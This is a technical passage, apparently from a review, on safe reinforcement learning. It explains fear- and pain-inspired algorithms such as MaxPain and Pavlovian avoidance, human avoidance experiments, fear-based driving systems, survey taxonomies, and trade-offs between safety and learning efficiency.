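A multi-step task cannot separate the explanations either if the researcher measures only how early people retreat. Suppose one person in the corridor expects to choose badly 20 per cent of the time and weighs the loss at 10. Another expects to do so only 5 per cent of the time but weighs the loss at 40. Room C is worth −2 to each of them, so both leave from B.

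The difference would appear if the researcher replaced the choice in room C with an automatic exit that fails one time in twenty:

| | Pessimistic about own choices | Sensitive to punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Going on from B with a free choice in C | −1 | −1 |
| Going on from B with the automatic exit | 0.5 | −1 |

The first person now continues, because the danger no longer depends on a choice they expect to get wrong, but the second still leaves. A task with single choices, like that of Yamamori and colleagues, could measure each person's sensitivity to punishment separately.

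Someone who distrusts the world might not believe the stated failure rate. Zorowitz and colleagues acknowledge that pessimism about how the environment responds, or about which state one is in, would produce much the same behaviour as pessimism about one's own choices. A therapist would need to challenge a different belief in each case.

Researchers can estimate some of these beliefs from behaviour. In *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour*, Granwald, Dayan and colleagues (2025) gave 279 people two tasks. In one, they could hand their money to a robber or pay to fight. In the other, they could let a machine break or pay to attempt a repair. The chance that fighting or repairing would succeed was hidden and specific to each robber or machine, which participants met four to eight times in a row. Their early choices therefore reflected how likely they initially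 thought acting was to work, and their later choices showed how they revised that belief.

A model with one initial belief shared by both tasks fit the data best. People with more optimistic beliefs reported slightly more positive moods. These tasks measure confidence in an action available now, so a test of the anxiety model would need to add a later choice.

Zorowitz and colleagues propose a test that includes a later choice. People usually prefer an option that leads to a further choice over one that does not, even when both give a 50% chance of winning 1 and a 50% chance of losing 1. One explanation is that they expect to pick the better alternative later. In the simulations, this preference weakened as β rose. Greater sensitivity to punishment would not obviously weaken it, because the possible loss would count for more under both options.

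## Algorithms modelled on fear and pain in the brain

Some researchers use findings about fear and pain in animals to design safer learning algorithms. Much of this work starts from evidence that the brain handles reward and punishment in partly separate systems.

An ordinary Q-value adds rewards and punishments together. Suppose a robot receives a punishment of 10 for damage when it crosses a bridge, and later finds a reward of 50 on the far side. Without discounting, the Q-value for crossing rises from −10 to 40, the same as for a harmless route to a reward of 40. The Q-value no longer shows that the bridge causes damage. A robot that stores punishment separately keeps the figure of 10 however large the reward becomes, and its designer can decide how much weight to give it.

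### MaxPain

Elfwing and Seymour (2017), in *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots*, proposed an algorithm called MaxPain that learns what to do and what not to do in parallel. It uses ordinary Q-learning for rewards. If p is the size of a punishment, as a positive number, the rule for punishments is

Q_p(s, a) ← Q_p(s, a) + η[p + γ max Q_p(s′, a′) − Q_p(s, a)]

Because of the maximum, Q_p(s, a) estimates the pain that would follow if the agent sought as much pain as possible from the next step on. The agent actually favours actions with a high reward value and a low pain value. If punishments are treated as negative rewards, learning Q_p this way is beta-pessimistic Q-learning with β = 1, applied only to punishment.

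MaxPain learns pain values by assuming that the agent will seek pain. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (Wang and Uchibe, 2024) shows why with a nine-by-nine maze that has a punishment of 0.1 for hitting a wall, no rewards, and γ at 0.9. If the update assumes that the agent will avoid pain, every state has a value of 0, because the agent can always stop or turn away. Under MaxPain's rule, a square beside a wall has a pain value of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, because the agent could keep hitting the wall forever. The value is 0.9 one square further away and 0.81 two squares further, so the agent gets a graded warning before it reaches the wall.

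Pain values alone are not enough to guide an agent. When Wang and Uchibe let an agent learn by trial and error in this maze, it soon learned to reach the goal quickly, but it then found two safe squares and stayed in them for long periods. The goal carried no reward in this test, so the agent had no incentive to leave them.

Elfwing and Seymour tested the full algorithm, with rewards as well as punishments, on a grid world and a delayed version of the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They report substantially better early learning and much safer behaviour.

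### Deep MaxPain and the TurtleBot mazes

Jiexin Wang, Elfwing and Uchibe later replaced the tables with neural networks. In their version, Deep MaxPain, one network learns a reward-seeking policy and another a pain-avoiding policy. The robot chooses its actions from a mixture of the two:

w × reward-seeking policy + (1 − w) × pain-avoiding policy

The weight w depends on the values in the current state. In the simplest scheme, the network with the larger value takes full control.

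The team tested Deep MaxPain on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that steers by camera and laser range-finder. Mahajan and Seymour report that learning to avoid pain early on helped the robot reach its goals later. Wang and Uchibe reused the three mazes in simulation to test a revised algorithm. The reward for reaching the goal was 5, and the punishment for each collision was 0.5. The discount factor was 0.99 for rewards and 0.9 for punishments.

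If the networks were perfectly accurate, a robot beside a wall would have a pain value of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The reward value could be at most 5, so pain avoidance would normally be in control there. Two moves further from the wall, the pain value would be 4.05, and the reward-seeking network would take over if the goal were within 21 steps. Because the discount factor for punishment is lower, the pain value falls much faster with distance from the wall than the reward value does with distance from the goal.

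The revised algorithm softens the maximum and minimum in the updates. With punishments as negative numbers, it values the next state at

(1/k) log(average over a′ of exp(kQ(s′, a′)))

This is the entropic risk measure from an earlier section, applied to the agent's next actions as if they were equally likely. Suppose two actions are worth 0 and −10. The formula gives −5 as k approaches 0, −6.2 when k is −0.1, and −9.3 when k is −1. By choosing k, a designer can set any degree of pessimism between the average and the minimum.

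Wang and Uchibe also address a shortage of data. A robot that avoids pain well collects few examples of it, so its pain network has little to learn from. They give each network its own memory of past experience and assign each experience at random, in proportion to how likely each policy was to produce it. If a pain-seeking policy would take an action 60 per cent of the time and the reward-seeking policy 20 per cent, the experience has a 75 per cent chance of going to the pain network.

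Over five trials per method in each maze, the softened algorithm generally took shorter paths and had fewer collisions than Deep MaxPain. Separate memories usually helped, although a single memory led to fewer collisions in the three-room maze. A softened Q-learning agent with one combined value for reward and punishment also avoided collisions well in two of the three mazes. This agent valued each next state by averaging over the actions available there. Some of MaxPain's benefit may therefore come from not assuming perfect later choices, which does not require a separate record of punishment. Wang and Uchibe note that the methods' relative performance was sensitive to their settings, and they show results only for the best setting of each softened method.

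### The Pavlovian avoidance model

Psychologists distinguish instrumental learning, in which people and animals learn which actions bring reward, from Pavlovian learning, in which they learn which situations predict harm and react to them in fixed ways, such as pulling away. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) combined the two in an algorithm they call Pavlovian avoidance learning, described in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*.

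The instrumental system is ordinary Q-learning, with rewards and punishments added together. The Pavlovian system learns only about punishment and stores one value for each state:

V_p(s) ← V_p(s) + η[p + γV_p(s′) − V_p(s)]

This update has no maximum, so V_p is the pain the agent can expect if it keeps behaving as it does now, whereas MaxPain estimates the most pain it could suffer. Rewards cannot lower V_p, but it falls if the agent visits the state without being hurt.

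A weight ω, between 0 and 1, combines the systems into a score for each action:

score of a withdrawal action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a) + ωV_p(s)

score of any other action = (1 − ω)Q(s, a)

The agent then picks an action using the softmax rule. Suppose the Q-values are 0.5 for continuing and 0.2 for withdrawing, and V_p is 0.4.

| ω | Score for going on | Score for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
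| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.38 |

Withdrawing scores higher once ω exceeds about 0.43. If a larger reward raises the Q-value for going on to 1.5, the threshold rises to about 0.76. The memory of pain, V_p, is still 0.4, but the larger reward can outweigh it. The fear system therefore discourages losses without setting a firm limit on them, unlike the cost budget in a constrained problem.

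### Associability and the flexible weight

With a fixed ω, the agent is as fearful on its thousandth visit as on its first. Mahajan and colleagues instead let ω depend on associability, a running average of the size of recent prediction errors. After each step, the agent updates it using the temporal-difference error δ from Q-learning:

Ω ← (1 − cη)Ω + cη|δ|

ω = min(κΩ, 1)

Here Ω is the associability, c sets how quickly it changes, and κ converts it into a weight. Fear has more influence when errors are large, because large errors suggest that the agent cannot yet predict what will happen. Earlier studies found that associability correlates with activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, and with changes in skin conductance during fear learning.

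In the main simulation, c was 0.6, η was 0.1 and κ was 6.5. If Ω starts at zero, an error of 1 raises it to 0.06 and ω to 0.39. If the predictions after that are all exact, Ω falls by 6 per cent per step and halves in about 11 steps.

The rule ignores the sign of the error, so a pleasant surprise increases fear as much as a painful one. An agent becomes more cautious when it first finds a goal worth 1. The rule also gives no protection at the beginning. Mahajan and colleagues had no principled way to choose a starting value for Ω in the simulations, so they set it to zero, which makes ω zero too. A first punishment of 0.1 then raises ω only to about 0.04.

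### Results in grid worlds

Mahajan and colleagues' main test was a grid world with a goal that gave a reward of 1 and several painful squares that each carried a penalty of 0.1. Ten per cent of moves slipped sideways. The agents learned for 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over 10 runs. They measured safety by total pain and efficiency by the total steps taken to reach the goal.

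With ω fixed at 0.1 or 0.5, the agent incurred less pain than one using only Q-learning. An ω of 0.5 was the safest fixed setting but required more steps. At 0.9, the agent had trouble reaching the goal, and because an episode ended only there, it did badly on both pain and number of steps. The agent with a flexible ω was almost as safe as the one with ω fixed at 0.5 and much more efficient. Its ω fell as it learned but levelled off near 0.42 because the random slips kept causing prediction errors.

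This supports the flexible rule, but the comparison is incomplete. The flexible weight settled between the fixed weights 0.1 and 0.5, and the main test included no fixed weight between them. Mahajan and colleagues also tuned c and κ separately for each environment to get a good balance of pain and steps. They claim only that some settings ease the conflict between the two, although further simulations with other settings and grids gave similar results.

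The fear agent also had the advantage of a built-in withdrawal reflex, which set the direction of retreat from each square. The researchers produced this reflex by training an agent in the same grid with punishments but no rewards, starting from random points. They assume that an animal would get the reflex from evolution. A robot in an unfamiliar building would need another source, such as a simulator or a rule for moving away from obstacles.

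A second environment, a T-shaped maze, shows a drawback of fear. The left arm leads to a reward of 0.1. The right arm leads to a reward of 1, but the agent must first cross painful squares that carry a total penalty of at least 0.5. After discounting, the right arm is slightly better, and an agent without fear chose the two arms about equally often. As the fixed ω increased, agents increasingly chose the left arm and learned less about the value of the right one.

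Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that an instrumental system alone might behave similarly if it were more sensitive to punishment. Ignoring discounting, the right arm is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If the agent counts every punishment double, the right arm is worth 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0, and the agent goes left without a separate fear system. They suggest that the fear system may be how the brain implements this sensitivity, but do not argue that it is necessary. The fear system's neural basis is better established than that of a general scaling of punishments.

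In a third environment, with three routes that had different amounts of pain, increasing the fixed weight to 0.7 made the agent safer. Above 0.7, the agent could suffer more pain and take more steps. It tried to stay on painless squares while searching for the goal, but the longer it searched, the more often random slips moved it onto painful ones.

### The jellyfish experiment

To test whether people adjust their fear in this way, Mahajan and colleagues showed 28 healthy volunteers a series of jellyfish in virtual reality. In each of 240 trials, the participant either reached out to touch the jellyfish or pulled their hand back, and might then receive a painful electric shock. The jellyfish came in four colours. For one colour, touching was the correct response and led to a shock 20 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for pulling back. For another, these figures were reversed.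 For the first 120 trials, the other two colours gave shocks half the time whatever the participant did, and then they followed the same two patterns as the others.

Participants received 88.96 shocks on average. Random choices would have led to about 120, and perfect choices from the start to about 66. The average corresponds to choosing correctly in about 79 per cent of the trials where the choice mattered.

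If fear has more influence when outcomes are uncertain, people should have pulled back by mistake more often in the first half, and their reaction times should have shown a similar bias. Neither effect was statistically significant in the direct behavioural measures. Mahajan and colleagues explain that these measures could not distinguish a fearful withdrawal from a random choice, or correct for participants' general tendency to reach out.

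The evidence for a flexible fear weight comes from comparing four models fitted to the choices. The first used simple instrumental learning. The second added a constant preference for touching or withdrawing, the third added a fixed fear weight, and the fourth made that weight flexible. The fourth model scored best on a standard estimate of how well a model predicts data left out of the fitting. It also came first when the researchers fitted reaction times as well as choices. Adding the constant preference improved the fit most, followed by making the fear weight flexible. The fourth model reproduced the timing of withdrawals well but was less accurate for touches.

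Uncertainty only fell during the task, so the fitted fear weight fell too. Practice, or getting used to the shocks, could also have made people less inclined to withdraw as the session went on. Mahajan and colleagues say a stricter test should include jellyfish that become less predictable. If associability controls fear, participants should then become more cautious again. The team also recorded brain, muscle and skin signals, which might have provided separate evidence of fear, but movement made them too noisy to analyse reliably.

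The experiment tests only whether expected pain produces an extra tendency to withdraw and whether that tendency changes over time. Every outcome was either a shock or nothing, so the experiment cannot show that people learn about punishment separately from reward.

In chronic pain, fear of movement can stop patients from discovering that moving has become safe. The model leads to a new question about whether this fear is too strong in general or fails to diminish when outcomes become predictable. If it fails to diminish, Mahajan and colleagues would expect training patients to recognise what they can control to work better than trying to reduce fear directly.

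### The controllability bonus

Gehring and Precup had already used prediction errors to make exploration safer in 2013. Their agent gives each action a controllability score C(s, a), which is minus the average size of its temporal-difference errors:

C(s, a) ← C(s, a) − η_c(|δ| + C(s, a))

Here η_c is a learning rate. The agent ranks actions by Q(s, a) + κC(s, a), so it prefers predictable actions if κ is positive.

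The gamble in the section on risk measures pays 10, 0 or −100 with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Once the agent has learned the gamble's average of 8, the average size of its errors is 0.9 × 2 + 0.09 × 8 + 0.01 × 108 = 3.6. The gamble then scores 8 − 3.6κ, and the agent prefers a certain 5 once κ exceeds about 0.83. But it would also reject the gamble's harmless mirror image, as it would under a variance penalty.

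Controllability and associability measure almost the same thing with opposite signs. Gehring and Precup's agent uses controllability to discourage particular unpredictable actions, whereas in the Pavlovian model unpredictability increases the influence of a fear system that has learned where pain occurs. If an agent has never been hurt, the fear system's V_p is zero everywhere, so surprises give the agent no particular reason to withdraw. The controllability bonus would still steer it away from unpredictable actions.

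### Fear of novelty

Many animals are wary of new objects that have never harmed them. Mahajan and Seymour interpret this wariness as a low starting value. Researchers have linked it to dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain. A low starting value also appeared earlier as a way to prevent a learning agent's first accident.

Low starting values can persist, like the anxious agent's old Q-values in the previous section, because an agent can't learn that an object is harmless unless something makes it approach. *“Feariosity”-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Efficient Autonomous End-to-End Navigation* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) combines fear with curiosity in a navigation method for ground vehicles, on the grounds that the brain balances the two during exploration.

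A single fixed starting value also fails to explain why animals often explore by repeatedly approaching and retreating. Mahajan and Seymour describe a proposal that the brain combines several value functions with different starting points, weighted according to the animal's current belief about the threat.

### Sensing damage

A robot needs to detect faults in its own body as well as dangers outside it. Engineers often detect such faults with a model that predicts sensor readings from motor commands. If a command should turn a joint by 10 degrees and the sensor measures 6, the difference suggests a fault. Mahajan and Seymour compare this monitoring with interoception, the brain's sense of the state of the body.

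The true extent of an injury is usually hidden, so an animal may benefit from probing a wound, which hurts now but can help it avoid a larger loss later. Other needs can also override protecting the injury. In work that Mahajan and Seymour describe, hunger or thirst suppressed lasting pain in animals, which allowed them to look for food or water. A robot with a fixed penalty for using a damaged wheel could not lower that penalty, even when its battery was about to run out.

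Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, compared two ways of using a damage signal while a robot learned to reach for objects. The signal was either an input, like a camera image, or a punishment subtracted from the reward. As an input, it reduced reaching errors, the amount of damage signalled, and the number of movements required. It also made learning less dependent on the network's random starting weights. Punishment could make all of these performance measures worse.

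In other reaching experiments they review, punishing a robot for hitting its joint limits sped up learning, so punishment is not always harmful. But the comparison shows that giving a robot information about damage as an input can improve its behaviour even without a penalty. With that input, the robot can choose different movements when a joint is under strain, whereas a penalty only lowers the value of the action it just took.

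### Comparisons with engineered methods

The studies of MaxPain and Pavlovian avoidance provide little evidence that these methods are better than engineered safety methods, because neither study compared them with one, such as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). Wang and Uchibe compared their algorithm with a deep Q-network, softened Q-learning and Deep MaxPain. Mahajan and colleagues borrowed the layout of their main grid from Gehring and Precup, but compared their flexible agent only with Q-learning and fixed-weight versions of itself.

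FNI-RL, a method for self-driving cars inspired by the amygdala, trains a driving agent to earn reward while limiting its total fear, and trains a second agent to cause as much fear as possible. NTU (2024), the Singapore university whose researchers helped develop it, reports that FNI-RL had fewer collisions and traffic violations than other driving programs in ambiguous situations. It also avoided collisions better than human drivers when a vehicle suddenly cut in.

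Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared FNI-RL and their own fear-based method, Brain-SAD, with several engineered driving systems. Brain-SAD predicts how surrounding traffic will develop and converts the predicted danger into a fear signal. While the signal is mild, the car follows a policy that maximises reward within a limit on fear, and it switches to an emergency policy when the signal is strong.

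The table shows some results from the hardest single junction, a simulated crossing with five streams of traffic and two cars that turn in suddenly. SafeAuto and SimLingo use language models that process images. Iso-Dream++ plans with a learned model of traffic, and CADRE relies on a specially designed reward. Success means finishing without a collision. The last column gives the typical time before the car would have hit another vehicle if neither had changed speed.

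| Method | Success rate | Median time to collision |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-SAD | 97.1% | 1.10 s |
| SafeAuto | 96.7% | 1.31 s |
| SimLingo | 96.3% | 1.20 s |
| Iso-Dream++ | 94.4% | 1.57 s |
| FNI-RL | 93.5% | 1.14 s |
| CADRE | 89.6% | 1.07 s |

Each figure is an average over three rounds of 150 episodes. Brain-SAD therefore failed about 13 times in 450 episodes and SafeAuto about 15, a difference too small to show that Brain-SAD is safer. Brain-SAD also drove closer to other cars than most of its competitors did, which Rong and colleagues describe as somewhat aggressive. FNI-RL did worse than several of the engineered systems. Rong and colleagues reproduced the competing methods and adapted them to their simulator, so those methods may be capable of better results.

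Removing parts of Brain-SAD reduced its performance. At a simpler junction, the emergency policy on its own succeeded 93.3 per cent of the time with its limits on steering and braking, and 82.0 per cent without them. But the "fear boundary" that sets the braking limit is a standard stopping-distance calculation, which an engineer could include in a safety filter without reference to the brain.

The policy for ordinary driving uses a Lagrange multiplier with predicted fear as the cost, so the results cannot show whether the benefit comes from the fear signal or from constrained optimisation. A direct test would run CPO or a standard multiplier method with the same traffic predictions and an ordinary collision cost, but Rong and colleagues did not include such a baseline in their comparison at these junctions.

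## How surveys divide safe reinforcement learning

The contrast between engineered and brain-inspired methods comes from the paper in which Mahajan and colleagues introduced the Pavlovian avoidance model. In the discussion, they describe a "dichotomy" in safe learning. Some researchers model people and animals with methods from computer science, such as worst-case optimisation and beta-pessimistic Q-learning, which Zorowitz and colleagues used to model anxiety. Others show that neuro-inspired algorithms are useful for safe learning, and Mahajan and colleagues place their own model in this second group.

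### Where an algorithm comes from and what it is for

This division depends on whether psychology borrowed an idea from engineering or engineering borrowed it from the study of the brain. The same algorithm can be borrowed in either direction. Mihatsch and Neuneier designed, as an engineering method, a rule that learns at different rates from outcomes that are better or worse than expected. Ten years later, Niv and colleagues fitted the same rule to people's choices between slot machines.

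An algorithm can come from engineering or neuroscience, and it can be used to train agents or to explain behavior. The division covers only two of these four combinations. It has no place for Constrained Policy Optimization, which engineers designed to train robots. The Pavlovian model fits the neuro-inspired side when it guides an agent through a grid world, but not when researchers use it to explain how volunteers avoided electric shocks.

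Even a method's origin can be hard to determine. The Pavlovian model uses associability, a concept from animal-learning theory, but calculates it from the errors of Q-learning. MaxPain was inspired by the brain's separate handling of punishment, but it learns pain values with a special case of Gaskett's engineering rule.

Mahajan and Seymour argue in their 2026 review that AI research has extensively formalised changes to the optimisation criterion, while neuroscience offers rich evidence about how to change exploration. But engineers have worked on exploration too. In the main summary table of García and Fernández's 2015 survey, 20 of the 30 entries change the exploration process. Most of these use demonstrations, a teacher's advice or other initial knowledge.

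### Criterion, practical question or type of constraint

García and Fernández acknowledge that constrained methods could belong to either the criterion class or the exploration class, because the agent still maximises its return. They put these methods in the criterion class because they judged that adding a constraint changes the criterion enough. They also observe that most criterion methods aim for a safe final policy, whereas most exploration methods aim for safety during learning. Later methods such as DOPE, which solves a constrained problem and stays within its budget while learning, do not fit this pattern.

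A method's class does not tell a designer which danger the method addresses. García and Fernández reproduce a grid world by Geibel and Wysotzki in which reaching a goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Some squares are error states, which end the attempt, and 21 per cent of moves go in the wrong direction. Three methods that all change the optimisation criterion give different results in this grid. The worst-case criterion cannot rank the policies, because they all have the same worst outcome. A variance penalty does little to discourage a policy that heads straight for an error state, because that policy almost always returns 0 and so has low variance. Penalising the probability of entering an error state does discourage it, because this is the only one of the three methods that measures the danger in the grid.

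Gu and colleagues organise their survey around five practical questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data that takes, where people have applied the methods, which benchmarks test them fairly, and what challenges remain. These questions divide the field's problems, so a single algorithm can appear under all five. They classify the algorithms by other distinctions, such as whether the agent has a model of its environment and whether it acts alone.

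Kushwaha and colleagues classify safety requirements by type of constraint. The usual requirement limits the expected total cost. Others limit the cost at every step, the probability of failure, or a risk measure such as CVaR. A requirement can also be a logical rule about the order of events, such as never entering an area until a signal has appeared. This classification helps designers state requirements precisely, but it is unclear where methods without a constraint fit.

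Surveys also disagree about whether robust reinforcement learning belongs in the field. Kushwaha and colleagues treat it as a related area because it deals with uncertainty instead of explicit constraints, while Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez include it. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe" in the literature: performing consistently, respecting constraints, pursuing the objective people intended, and accepting human intervention. A robust agent could perform consistently without being safe in the other three senses.

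### Watkins's categories of innate knowledge

Mahajan and Seymour combine the 2015 division with a list from Christopher Watkins's 1989 thesis. Watkins described six kinds of innate knowledge that can guide learning:

- physical capacities, such as a bird's long beak
- subjective reward systems
- methods of representation and approximation
- initial policies, value functions and models
- limits on policies, value functions and models
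- tendencies to experiment

Mahajan and Seymour use this to show what kind of prior knowledge each safe method relies on, although Watkins did not intend it as a classification of such methods. They also record which part of the standard learning rule each method changes. For instance, an animal's fear of new objects comes under initial values, while a constrained Markov decision process combines a reward system with limits.

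Safety need not come from the learning algorithm. For example, a motor too weak to injure anyone protects people regardless of what the agent learns, although the review's table lists no method under physical capacities.

The categories are too broad to separate some of the methods. Worst-case learning and robust Markov decision processes both come under representation and limits. The review's description of how the learning rule changes is more informative, but it puts Q-hat-learning and beta-pessimistic Q-learning in one row, as methods that replace an optimistic view of future actions. Only beta-pessimistic Q-learning does this, because Q-hat-learning is pessimistic about chance rather than future actions.

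### What each method guards against

For a designer choosing a method, the danger it addresses and the information it needs matter more than its origin.

| Method | What it changes | What it guards against | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-hat-learning | Uses the worst outcome instead of the average | Bad luck, however rare | High starting values |
| Beta-pessimistic Q-learning | Value of the next state | Losing control of later actions | Pessimism weight |
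| Robust Markov decision process | Transition model | Wrong probabilities | Uncertainty set |
| CVaR | Score given to a range of returns | Bad luck in the worst fraction of outcomes | Risk level |
| Pessimistic value estimates | Values where data are scarce | Overestimates from limited data | Size of the penalty |
| Constrained Markov decision process | Adds a limit to the objective | Measured harm | Cost signal and budget |
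| DOPE | Policies the agent may run while learning | Exceeding the budget during learning | Safe baseline policy and its cost |
| Shield | Actions the agent may take | Entering forbidden states | List of forbidden states and a model |
| Controllability bonus | Ranking of actions | Unpredictable results | Weight on the bonus |
| MaxPain | Adds separate pain values | Rewards hiding damage | Punishment signal and mixing weight |
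| Pavlovian avoidance | Ranking of withdrawal actions | Pain, mainly while predictions are poor | Punishment signal, withdrawal reflex and scaling |

The last two methods need a separate measure of harm, as constrained methods do. But Mahajan and colleagues extract their punishment signal p from the ordinary reward R:

p = −min(R, 0)

Any harm that the reward omits is therefore missing from p as well. A reward can also cancel out a punishment in the same step. If a robot earns 1 and suffers damage of 0.1 in one step, R is 0.9 and p is 0. A constrained method with its own damage sensor would still record the 0.1.

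### Controllability, associability and fear as a soft constraint

Algorithms with different origins can be similar. Gehring and Precup's controllability bonus came from computer science, and the associability used in the Pavlovian model came from research on conditioning in animals, but both are running averages of the size of prediction errors. The division by origin separates them, while Mahajan and Seymour put them in the same row of their table.

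García and Fernández point out that controllability would move to their other class if a designer used it as a constraint, and that the algorithm would then behave differently. The gamble from the section on risk measures has an average of 8 and a controllability of −3.6. With a bonus weight of 0.5, it scores 8 − 0.5 × 3.6 = 6.2, which is higher than a guaranteed 5. If the designer instead required controllability of at least −2, the agent would have to take the 5, whatever the gamble's average.

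Fear is harder to classify. Mahajan and colleagues suggest viewing the fear system as a controller that keeps constraint violations low, and the 2026 review calls it a soft constraint. But a Lagrange multiplier rises when cost exceeds the budget, while the flexible fear weight rises with surprise. If a route always causes damage of 0.4 and the budget is 0.2, the multiplier keeps rising for as long as the agent uses the route. The fear weight falls towards zero once the agent can predict the damage exactly, even though the damage continues.

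In a fully predictable environment, a flexible fear weight changes exploration but not the final objective. A fixed weight keeps distorting choices after learning ends, so it is more like a change of criterion. A flexible weight can also keep distorting choices in an unpredictable environment, as in the main grid-world test, where it never fell to zero.

### The wrong problem or the wrong solution

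Mahajan and colleagues also compare fear with CVaR, using a framework from psychiatry by Quentin Huys and colleagues that distinguishes between solving the wrong problem correctly, solving the right problem wrongly, and solving the right problem correctly in an unfortunate environment. In this framework, CVaR is the correct solution to the wrong problem, because it is based only on the lower tail of returns. A fear bias is the wrong solution to the right problem, because it distorts the choices of an agent that still has the ordinary objective. The 2026 review replaces "wrong problem" with the milder "approximate problem".

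The argument assumes that average return is the right objective, but Mahajan and colleagues warn that later rewards cannot make up for some damage, and that an animal has only one life. If they are right, an objective that gives extra weight to disasters may be closer to what the animal needs.

Part of the disagreement disappears if the model represents death properly. Suppose an animal can either forage safely for 5 units of food a day or take a daily gamble with a 90 per cent chance of 10 units, a 9 per cent chance of nothing and a 1 per cent chance of death. If the model records death as a loss of 100 units and lets the animal carry on, the gamble averages 8 units a day and looks better. If death ends all later rewards, an animal that gambles every day survives for about 100 days on average and collects about 900 units over 1,000 days, compared with 5,000 from safe foraging. An animal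 that maximises its average return should therefore forage safely, even without CVaR or fear.

Mahajan and Seymour similarly suggest that major injuries may belong in an agent's model of its world and body rather than in its reward function. A numerical cost for an injury would then approximate the rewards that the injury prevents the agent from obtaining.

Behaviour alone may not reveal which problem an agent is solving. An agent that optimises CVaR can make the same choices as one that maximises its average return under a pessimistic model. An agent more sensitive to punishment may behave like one with a fear system while correctly solving a different problem.

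The two explanations make different predictions when withdrawing causes harm. For one colour of jellyfish in the virtual-reality experiment, touching led to a shock 20 per cent of the time and pulling back did so 80 per cent of the time. Touching has at least as high a CVaR at every risk level, so an agent that knows these odds never has a reason to prefer pulling back. In the Pavlovian model, with expected pain of 0.5, pulling back scores higher once the fear weight exceeds about 0.55.

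Mahajan and colleagues fitted a fixed fear weight to the volunteers' choices and found that it was reliably above zero. This is evidence for a bias towards withdrawing, though none of the four models they compared used CVaR.

### The safety-efficiency trade-off

In their review, Mahajan and Seymour describe a tension between minimising harm and collecting reward efficiently, which they suggest may be fundamental. In support, they cite one theoretical paper as showing that stricter constraints inevitably slow the learning of reward, and another as proving a trade-off between risk sensitivity and sample efficiency (how little experience an agent needs).

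The first paper addresses a different question. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, studied how to stop the oscillation that affects cost multipliers. ReLOAD replaces each gradient with twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. For the multiplier, this gives

λ ← max(0, λ + η(2C_now − C_before − d))

If the cost has risen from 18 to 22 and the budget d is 20, the standard update uses an excess of 2. ReLOAD uses 2 × 22 − 18 − 20 = 6, so the penalty rises faster. Moskovitz and colleagues also show that changing only one of the two updates does not always stop the cycling.

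Their main result for constrained problems is that the latest policy and multiplier converge to a solution if the step size is between 0 and 1/2. It applies to an idealised version of the algorithm, not to neural networks. A related theorem shows that, under stronger conditions, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. Neither result relates the speed of learning to how strict the constraint is.

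Experiments with ReLOAD on a simulated walker with a height limit suggest that a very strict limit can make training more stable. With moderate limits, a standard method oscillated between walking normally and lying on the ground, while ReLOAD learned to walk on its knees. Extreme limits largely avoided the oscillation because one objective dominated the other.

Stricter limits restrict the reward an agent can eventually earn because they leave it fewer policies to choose from. In the earlier two-policy example, lowering the budget from 20 to 15 reduces the best average reward from 8 to 7. This reduction would occur even if the agent needed no time to learn.

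The second paper does prove a trade-off. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 paper that shares its title with several others, Yingjie Fei and colleagues studied agents with exponential utility. Each episode has H steps, and every reward is between 0 and 1. Regret is the total shortfall from the best risk-adjusted score. If there are enough episodes and each is long enough, the expected regret of any algorithm is at least a constant times

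[(exp(θH/2) − 1)/θ] × √(T log T)

Here T is the total number of steps and θ is the strength of the risk preference. When θ is 0.1, the first factor is about 6.5 for episodes of 10 steps and about 1,474 for episodes of 100. As θ approaches zero, the factor approaches half the episode length H, which is 5 and 50 for these episodes. Average regret per episode shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so reaching a given average regret under the bound takes more episodes when θ is 0.1 than when it is near zero, about 1.7 times as many when H is 10 and about 870 times as many when H is 100.

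Exponential utility gives enormous weight to rare, very low returns. With θ at 0.1 and episodes of 100 steps, a return of 0 counts about 22,000 times as much as a return of 100. The agent therefore needs an accurate estimate of how often very low returns occur, which is hard to get because they are rare.

This theorem is about sensitivity to risk, which differs from safety. The bound is equally high for an agent that seeks risk, so such an agent needs as much experience as one that avoids it. Regret measures the shortfall in the agent's own risk-adjusted score, so an agent can have high regret without causing harm. The theorem also applies when there are no punishments, whereas Mahajan and Seymour say that the safety-efficiency trade-off disappears in that case. The 2025 paper cites the theorem more carefully, as consistent with its view if safety includes risk.

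One paper concerns whether training converges and the other the data needed to optimise one particular risk measure, so the two do not establish a single general law.

The experiments in earlier sections also gave mixed results. DOPE earned less reward in order to stay within its cost limit, as expected from the trade-off between safety and reward. But Klima and colleagues' pessimistic agents collected more reward early in training, partly because they fell less often, and in Mahajan and colleagues' grid world a very high fear weight made the agent less safe and slower.

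The choice of measure also affects how well an agent appears to balance safety and efficiency. Mahajan and colleagues divide each agent's pain and steps by the worst agent's figure for each, then illustrate the balance with a score of 1/(pain² + steps²). Suppose one agent suffers 50 units of pain in 800 steps and another suffers 80 in 500. If the worst figures are 100 and 1,000, the two agents tie at about 1.1. Adding a third agent that takes 2,000 steps changes their scores to 2.4 and 1.4, although neither agent's behaviour has changed. The researchers therefore recommend comparing pain and steps directly and using the score only as a teaching aid.
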